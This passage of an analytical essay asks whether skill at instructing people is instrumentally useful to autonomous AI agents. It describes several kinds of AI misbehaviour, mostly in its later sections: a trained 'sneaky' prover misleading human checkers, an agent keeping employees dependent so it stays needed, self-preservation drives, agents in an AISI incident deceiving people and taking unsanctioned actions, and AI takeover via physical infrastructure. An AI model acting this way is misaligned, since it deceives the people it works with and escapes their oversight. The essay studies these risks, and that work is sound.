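A more direct test is to give the same text to both kinds of recipient. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) did this with ten simple video games whose rules players had to discover. The study had 120 human players, who each played five games, and a computer player that combined a language model with explicit reasoning about what the rules might be. Some players started with advice from an earlier player, human or computer. The table shows how much the advice improved a learning score that runs from 0 to 1, compared with playing without advice.

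| Who wrote the advice | Gain for people | Gain for the computer player |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| The computer player | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The computer's advice helped both human and computer players, although nobody had trained the computer separately for each. Like a good brief, the advice stated the goal, the dangers and how to avoid them. People did about equally well with advice from the computer or from other people, since the difference of 0.03 could easily be chance. The computer player learned less from people's messages, which often contained analogies such as "orange is like terminator" or general tips about strategy. Unlike human readers, it couldn't use these.

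Human-written messages that helped human players more also tended to help the computer player more, but the correlation was only 0.17. One player's result is a noisy measure of how good a message was, so the true relationship could be stronger. The computer player also differs from an ordinary subagent. A plain language model, Llama 3.1 70B, did not learn significantly better with advice and solved the first level of only three games. Newer models would probably make better use of the advice.

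*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with written procedures. GPT-4o read 320 conversations between tutors and children, along with an expert's reply to each child's mistake, and wrote out the steps that experts seemed to follow. The researchers gave these steps to GPT-4o and to people who had never tutored mathematics, and asked both to reply to new mistakes. They compared the steps with three other guides, including one that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors.

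GPT-4o's guide based on the conversations worked best for both GPT-4o and the novices. Compared with no guide, it raised the quality of GPT-4o's replies by 0.72 points on a ten-point scale and the novices' by 0.93. The guide based on interviews raised them by about 0.47 and 0.41. GPT-4o also did the scoring, so it may have favoured replies that followed its own advice. For the novices, the conversation guide was clearly better than the interview guide only in how caring it made their replies. The novices had also seen worked examples, so they didn't depend on the text alone. But the result fits Colas and colleagues' finding that clear, complete instructions can serve both kinds of reader.

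Humans and models can also need different things from instructions. The survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023) describes instructions that researchers had adjusted to raise a model's score and that ended up incoherent, irrelevant or even misleading to a human reader. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) cites earlier research in which models did about as well with misleading or irrelevant prompts as with proper ones. An instructor rewarded for its recipient's success learns little if the recipient can succeed whatever it reads. These findings concern models from 2023 or earlier, which followed instructions less reliably than current ones do.

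### Training models to be legible to people

Developers have also tried to make models' reasoning easier for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), then at OpenAI, trained a large model on school mathematics, using a smaller model as a stand-in for a human reader. The small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The large model, the prover, received more reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it played a "helpful" role, and for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier when it played a "sneaky" one. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeated.

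As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately but the sneaky ones less accurately. Practice on a machine reader therefore also made the model better at misleading people. Kirchner and colleagues found this transfer from small models to people surprising. It suggests that an orchestrator could learn to write more clearly for people by writing for weaker models, at least if the reward depends on whether the reader can follow the reasoning.

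A prover trained only to get the right answer was more accurate but harder to check than one trained to be legible. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost by training for legibility a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a separate model to rewrite its solutions so they are easy to check. It reports no loss of accuracy but leaves tests with human readers to future work. If this works, an agent could use one model to decide what needs doing and another to explain it to each recipient.

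Being able to check a solution also differs from being able to carry out an instruction. A customer can verify that a refund is correct without knowing how to issue one.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these studies trained a model to brief machines and then tested whether its instructions helped people succeed more often, or did the reverse. *Sherpa* comes close, because its teacher trained only with machine students. 96 high school teachers compared single replies from the trained and untrained versions, and preferred the trained one in 79.6% of the judgements that weren't ties. But nobody tested whether human students learned more from it.

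Researchers could test whether the two skills are the same by training three copies of one model. The first would learn to brief subagents and the second to tutor people, each rewarded for what its recipients achieved. The third would get the same amount of training in solving the same problems without explaining them, to show how much of any improvement comes from knowing the subject better. The researchers would then have all three copies, and a fourth without this extra training, each instruct and teach both new subagents and new people. They would measure instruction by how well recipients did the task, and teaching by how well those recipients later did a similar task without help.

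If briefing and teaching are the same skill, the first copy should do better than the third at instructing and teaching people, and the second should do better than the third at briefing subagents. If the first copy improves only with subagents, it has learned something specific to machines. If the first copy helps people finish the task but not the later one, instruction carries over between recipients but teaching needs separate training. The human part would be expensive because the researchers would need about 390 people per copy for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60%. Starting with short tasks such as the refund could reduce the cost.

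### When it pays to teach

Even if an agent can teach, it often has no reason to. Teaching pays when

*n* × *s* > *T*

where *T* is the extra cost of teaching rather than just instructing, *s* is the saving on each later task, and *n* is the number of later tasks. Suppose teaching the permanent employee to handle returns costs an extra $40 and saves $3 on each later return, because the employee no longer has to wait for instructions. After 13 returns, the agent has saved $39 and is still a dollar short. It comes out ahead on the fourteenth.

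A gig worker hired once never reaches that point. An employee may, but could leave first. If the employee has a probability *p* of leaving before each return, the expected saving is *s* × (1 − *p*) / *p*, which is $57 at 5% and $27 at 10%. The lesson is worth giving if *p* is below about 7%. Above that, the agent should go on giving instructions.

An employee's time may cost more than the AI tutoring itself. Northcutt and colleagues' AI tutors cost between $0.07 and $21.24 per session, compared with about $75 for an hour with a human tutor. If the shop pays the employee $20 an hour, an hour's lesson would cost $20.07 with the cheapest model and $41.24 with the most expensive. At $3 per return, the cheapest lesson would pay for itself on the seventh return and the most expensive on the fourteenth.

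The saving also depends on whether the lesson carries over to new cases. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms with pupils who received help after making a mistake. After written hints, 53.3% answered the first question of the next topic correctly, compared with 61.7% after a conversation with a human tutor and 66.8% after one with Google's LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. Written hints are more like a brief than a conversation is, because they cannot respond to the pupil, so an agent that only sends briefs may leave its employees less able to handle unfamiliar returns.

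A subagent forgets the lesson when its task ends, so the agent has to write notes for later subagents. The same calculation applies, except that many subagents can read one note on the same day, and each spends tokens reading it. *Artifact Distillation* (2026) tested whether notes could help Claude Haiku 4.5 with tasks on which the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 did better. On a spatial reasoning task, the notes closed half the gap between the two models. On a word-grouping puzzle with a gap of nearly the same size, they closed none. The most popular note for that puzzle recommended a check that Haiku already made in 87% of its answers.

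*Artifact Distillation* concludes that a note helps only if it applies to many tasks and supplies a step the reader is missing. The agent therefore has to know what its subagents leave out when they work without notes, much as a tutor has to know which step a pupil keeps skipping. The reader also has to see the note at the right moment, a condition that Luna's handbook did not meet.

### Would an agent rather keep its workers dependent?

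An agent might decide not to teach even when teaching would save money, because an employee who can handle returns alone can ask for higher pay, take the skill to another shop, or show the owners that they don't need the agent. An agent that benefits from being needed could give the right answer every time without explaining the method. If each return that the employee can't handle alone is worth *d* to the agent, teaching saves it only *s* − *d* per return. The agent breaks even on the twentieth return if *d* is $1, and never breaks even if *d* is $3 or more.

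Dependence also has drawbacks for the agent. A dependent employee can't correct a bad instruction, needs the agent's attention for every lamp, and is stuck whenever the agent is offline, as at Andon Market. For an agent whose goal is the shop's profit, these drawbacks may easily outweigh the benefit of being needed. That benefit matters more to an agent that expects its owners to replace it, or to a company that charges for each answer.

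Dependence can also develop without anyone wanting it. Northcutt and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which unrestricted AI help improved high school students' performance in mathematics practice but lowered their scores when they later worked alone. But they also cite a 2026 study by Contractor and Reyes, who found that knowledge test scores rose after people had studied and written with AI. Both studies measured effects on learners, so they don't show whether an agent with something to gain would choose to keep people dependent.

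The objection gives an agent a reason not to teach, but skill at giving instructions is still just as useful to the agent, because an employee who depends on it needs instructions that work for every return. A developer could test whether an agent prefers to keep employees dependent by telling some copies that a trained employee would no longer need them, then checking whether those copies explain less than the others.

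## Whether instructional skill is instrumentally useful to autonomous agents

Something is instrumentally useful if it helps an agent reach its goal, whatever the goal is. Money is the usual example. Skill at giving instructions may be another, if agents' success depends on it often enough. For instance, an agent running a lamp shop needs its employee to enter refunds correctly, whether its goal is to make a profit, promote low-energy bulbs, or pay for a chess tournament.

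### The argument in four premises

1. Autonomous agents meet tasks that they cannot do alone, or cannot do cheaply.
2. The people and models that could do these tasks need instructions.
3. Better instructions make a recipient more likely to succeed.
4. Giving such instructions takes the same skill as teaching people.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that instructional skill is useful to agents. If premise 4 is also true, a developer who trains a system to teach algebra gives it an ability it could use for goals nobody intended.

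Each premise is true at least sometimes. An agent may need a person to do physical work such as painting a wall, and a subagent can't know what the orchestrator left out of its brief. Tellex and colleagues' furniture-assembly robots got more accurate help when they made specific requests. Premise 4 has the least direct support, because nobody has tested whether practice at briefing machines makes a model better at teaching people.

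The argument also works only if its premises hold for the same tasks. Suppose an agent needs help with 40 of its 100 tasks. In 25 of those, the recipient already knows the job and needs only an address and a time, like the person who delivered the convention's beer. In the other 15, better wording would turn failure into success three times. Instructional skill then changes the outcome of only three tasks, though those could still matter a lot if the rest of the plan depends on them.

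### Does it count as a convergent goal?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. It can't win if somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to get money to pay for chess books and tutors.

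Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain achievements because these would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. He called this instrumental convergence. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources, but not explaining things to others.

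Two of Bostrom's deliberately odd goals suggest that instructional skill could serve almost any goal, but in fewer situations than money could. An agent that wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay has no hands, so it needs people to dig samples. They have to know how deep to dig, whether to dry the sand before weighing it, and whether the sand under the hotels counts. An agent that calculates digits of pi needs only a computer and electricity until a part fails and someone has to replace it.

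Bostrom similarly argues that the usefulness of a cognitive ability depends on the agent's goals and situation. An agent with reliable expert advice, for example, may need little knowledge of its own. He also cites the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. An agent that no longer depended on recipients would likewise have little use for instructional skill.

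Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, provides a more formal way to think about this. He represents an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events. The value of a tree *t* to an agent with goals *u* is

*u*(*t*) = the highest expected utility of any strategy available in *t*

A skill that the agent is free to ignore adds strategies without removing any, so it can't lower this maximum. On these assumptions, instructional skill that takes no resources never hurts an agent and sometimes helps it, whatever its goals are. The same is true of any other skill that meets these conditions, so the result doesn't show that instructional skill is especially useful. The result fails if other people react to the skill, for example by trusting a very articulate agent less. Tarsney is concerned with power, and concludes that calling it a convergent goal is partly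 right but may predict little, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals.

Critics of instrumental convergence mostly object to the step from claiming that something would help agents reach many goals to claiming that agents are likely to pursue it. Thorstad (2026) separates these two claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument about instructional skill needs only the first claim. An AI tutor, for example, doesn't have to seek the skill, because it gets it from its developer in training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) concludes that such critiques leave the safety concern standing but change what its supporters have to show.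 For instructional skill, they would have to show how useful the skill is to an agent.

### What better instructions are worth

An agent should delegate a task when

*p* × *V* − (wages + briefing + checking) > *N*

where *p* is the recipient's chance of success, *V* is the value of the finished task, and *N* is the net result the agent would get without delegating. Suppose a task is worth $100, and delegating it costs $20 in wages, $4 for the brief and $6 for checking. If the recipient has a 50% chance of success, the agent nets 50 − 30 = $20 on average. If better instructions raise the chance to 80%, it nets 80 − 30 = $50.

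The skill isn't always worth the full $30, because the agent may have a better option than delegating badly.

| The agent's net result without delegating | Best result with poor instructions | Best result with good instructions | Value of the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20, by delegating | $50, by delegating | $30 |
| $35 | $35, by doing it alone | $50, by delegating | $15 |
| $85 | $85, by doing it alone | $85, by doing it alone | $0 |

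Skill matters more when failure does damage. If a failed attempt also ruins $60 worth of materials, delegating loses $10 on average with poor instructions and gains $38 with good ones. An agent that explains badly would then leave the task undone unless it could do it alone. Skill matters less to an agent that pays only for success. With the original figures, if the agent holds the $20 in escrow until the job is done, delegating gains $30 on average with poor instructions and $54 with good ones. The difference is now only $24 because the worker bears part of the cost of failure.

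A language model can write a longer brief for a few cents, so most of the cost of a good brief comes from finding out what to put in it. Small improvements can add up for an agent that delegates often. In AOrchestra's test, subagents with well-chosen context solved four more tasks out of 50 than subagents with none. If that difference is real, good briefing is worth about eight cents on a task worth $1, or about $800 a day to an orchestrator that delegates 10,000 such tasks daily. An agent that only hires a painter twice a year would gain far less.

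### Could an agent use copies or robots instead?

An agent that can copy itself may not need to instruct others. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro describes a chess robot that would try to break into other machines and copy itself onto them. Bostrom writes that software agents might be able to download skills, so they would not need to teach one another.

Copying doesn't remove the need for a brief, though. A copy that starts with the orchestrator's full context window has no more room to work in than the orchestrator does, and one that starts with an empty window has none of the information the orchestrator has read. This could change if future models can share their working memory directly instead of writing messages.

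Delegating a goal is riskier than delegating a single task. Omohundro suggests that a system might protect itself by making copies or creating "proxy agents" that promote its goals. He argues that it would still have a reason to preserve itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to those goals than of anyone else's. An agent that builds a proxy therefore has to specify what it wants very carefully, which is much harder than asking for a table of factory openings.

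Robots would replace people in the physical jobs that copies can't do. They also need instructions, as OpenAI's laboratory robot did, but they don't need encouragement or a reason to take the job, and their software can report exactly how it interpreted the instructions. Copies and robots therefore weaken premise 4 more than the other three. Agents still have plenty of instructing to do, but much of it has little to do with teaching people.

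### Could it pay for experts?

Luna got a working alarm by hiring ADT, whose installers already knew how to fit one. For the $100 task, suppose an expert costs $45, including the brief and checking, and succeeds 90% of the time after reading a single sentence. The agent then nets $45. It would net $50 from an ordinary worker with good instructions, so instructional skill is now worth only $5 instead of $30. If the expert costs $75, the agent nets $15, which is less than it nets from an ordinary worker with poor instructions, so the skill is worth $30 again.

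How much explanation an agent can avoid by hiring experts therefore depends on their price and supply. Experts also lack some of the information they need. An installer knows how to wire an alarm, but someone who knows the shop has to tell them which door the staff use at night. There may also be no experts to hire for new work. GPT-5's best joining reaction was apparently new, so even the experienced scientists who tested its protocols needed instructions.

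Most jobs that agents now pay people to do seem simpler than this. The typical listing on RentAHuman needed little explanation, so payment is a better substitute for instructional skill in today's small jobs than in complicated ones. An agent also needs money to use this substitute.

### Could it persuade or deceive people instead?

An agent without money might be able to talk people into helping. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and one with a canvasser by 6.6 pence.

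Persuasion could therefore reduce the wages an agent has to pay. But even an eager volunteer needs to know which wall to paint. The experiment tested requests for a simple donation, so it didn't measure how well persuasion works when the task is hard to understand.

The long, rapid messages that made AI systems persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political opinions would also make them poor instructors. The systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted how far people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were accurate.

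A brief with 37 claims would be harder to use, and a false claim could ruin the work. Too much context seemed to hurt AOrchestra's subagents, and wrong explanations hurt Saha and colleagues' students. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot, so a person who feels well informed may still be unable to do the job.

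The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again, mostly about ten months later, the systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This hardly matters to an agent that wants one donation, but an agent with employees would have to keep persuading them, and paying them wages is probably more reliable.

Deception is another way to get help, especially when an honest explanation would make someone refuse. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described in its *Incident Report* how agents working on a difficult security exercise took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Some of these actions involved deceiving people, which nobody had told the agents to do. A human reviewer refused the most serious request. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched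 off some safety filters. It can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and it isn't certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

The incident shows that an agent may turn to deception when the truth wouldn't get it what it needs. Deception replaces honest agreement more than it replaces instruction, since a deceived person still has to know what to do. An agent that lies to one person may also lose the cooperation of others. The same report describes an agent instructing other agents. It left public messages offering to work with others on the exercise, along with instructions for reusing what it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Those instructions served a course of action that AISI had not approved.

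### A brief is not a lesson

If agents need to write good briefs, they can use the skills that brief-writing shares with tutoring, but they may have little use for tutoring's other skills. How useful tutor training is to agents therefore depends on which skills it improves, and a developer could measure each skill separately.

### A period when people work under AI direction

Agents' need for human workers may grow much larger before it shrinks. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider what could happen once AI can do most mental work but robots are still scarce. They expect physical work to take longer to automate because it is more varied, happens in messier conditions and leaves less data to learn from.

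In the first of their three stages, people do the physical work under AI direction. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch and advise each of them as they work. The system could also improve whole factories and coordinate many people on one project. In the second stage, robots gradually replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, very small machines take over production.

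Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They attribute a factor of about two to more productive workers, three to better-run organisations, and two to people moving into manual work when AI takes over their mental work. These multiply to 12, so the tenfold figure is rounded. Only the first factor depends directly on instructing individuals, but the last would create many people who need instruction, since a former accountant on a building site has to learn things a builder already knows.

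The estimate for individual workers relies partly on studies in which the best workers at a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker. Advice can't close all of that gap, because some workers are stronger, quicker or better equipped. If the best worker produces twice as much as the average one and knowledge explains half of the difference, perfect advice would raise the average worker's output by 50%. Judging by the GuideMe tests, current systems would also struggle to time the advice well. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and say that directing workers this way might take away some of their freedom.

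The stage ends because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Further demand then drives the development of robots, and people keep only the jobs in which they still have a strong advantage. In the model above, better robots raise *N*, the agent's net result without human help, until it reaches around the $85 at which skill at instructing people is worth nothing.

Building enough robots to replace human workers could still take years. The world's stock of industrial robots last doubled in six years, and Davidson and Hadshar think it would take years to produce millions of humanoid robots even once the design was perfected. They tentatively estimate that, with abundant AI labour, self-replicating robots could double in number in about a year. The need for human workers could therefore be temporary but still last long enough for instructional skill to matter.

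An AI system with goals its developers didn't intend would depend on people most during this period. Workers could stop it by refusing to follow its instructions, which would no longer be possible once robots did the work. Davidson and Hadshar point out that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure. Better instructions could let the system build that infrastructure sooner and with fewer workers, though those workers could still refuse.

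### What follows for differential development

If agents can use instructional skill, developers can't assume that improving it helps only people. But this alone isn't a reason to avoid developing it. Agents can also use mathematics, translation and reading, and a policy that allowed only skills useless to agents would allow very little. A better test is whether a capability helps people more, relative to how much it helps agents, than the alternatives do.

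Suppose a developer can spend the same budget on training a tutor or on training a model to write software. Training the tutor raises pupils' later test scores by 10 points and agents' success at delegated tasks by 2 points. Training the software model raises test scores by 1 point and agents' success by 8. Both help agents, but a much larger share of the tutor's benefit goes to people. If the tutor's figures were 3 and 6 instead, the case for funding it first would be much weaker. The two scores measure different things, so the developer would also have to decide how much a point on each matters.

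How much harm agents' gains cause depends on their goals. Thorstad doubts that AI systems will develop goals as extreme as many arguments about catastrophe require. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. An answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent will do over a long task. AISI's incident suggests this, though AISI tested different models under unusual conditions.

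Some people doubt that anyone can separate helpful technology from harmful technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that the parts of technology were so "intertwined" that nothing short of ending all technological progress would hold back a particular one in the long run. Instructional skill illustrates this difficulty. But differential development needs only a useful head start, not a permanent separation. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* adds that people can often speed up a beneficial application on their own, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require wide agreement. For example, a charity could fund a better tutor without waiting for others to agree.

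Speeding up the development of an AI application could also speed up AI progress in general. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that this is less concerning for applications peripheral to core AI progress, such as automated negotiation tools. Tutoring may be less peripheral than it looks, since Cetin and colleagues' work on explanation also produced better problem-solvers.

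There is a good case for advancing AI's teaching ability early, even though agents will use it. Agents mostly brief other machines, and when they deal with people, they can often hire someone who already knows the job. Most of Luna's and Mona's failures came from poor memory, follow-up or judgement, which training as a tutor might not have fixed. Companies already train orchestrators to write better briefs because it makes their products more useful, so agents will get much of the skill anyway. Extra work on tutoring would mainly change how much people learn. People who learned more would also be better able to notice a bad instruction, as the baristas in Stockholm did with the eggs.

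Instructional skill becomes more useful to an agent as its plans improve. Suppose an agent's plan is right 30% of the time and recipients carry out a right plan successfully 50% of the time, so the agent achieves its goal 15% of the time. If better instructions raise the recipients' success rate to 80%, the agent achieves its goal 24% of the time, a gain of 9 points. Once the agent's plans are right 90% of the time, the same improvement in instructions raises its success rate from 45% to 72%, a gain of 27 points. Perfecting its plans instead would add only 5 points. A very capable agent without a body could therefore gain more from learning to explain than from getting better at planning. The improvement would also reach every copy of the model at once, whereas each recipient has to learn separately.

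These positions differ most on how much agents would gain from tutor training beyond what they will get from training as orchestrators. If agents would gain very little, it hardly matters how useful instructional skill is to them. A developer could try to limit the gain by focusing tutor training on the skills agents need least, such as holding back answers and keeping pupils interested. But this could leave out much of what helps pupils, including the kind of practice with varied students that helped *Sherpa*'s teacher most.
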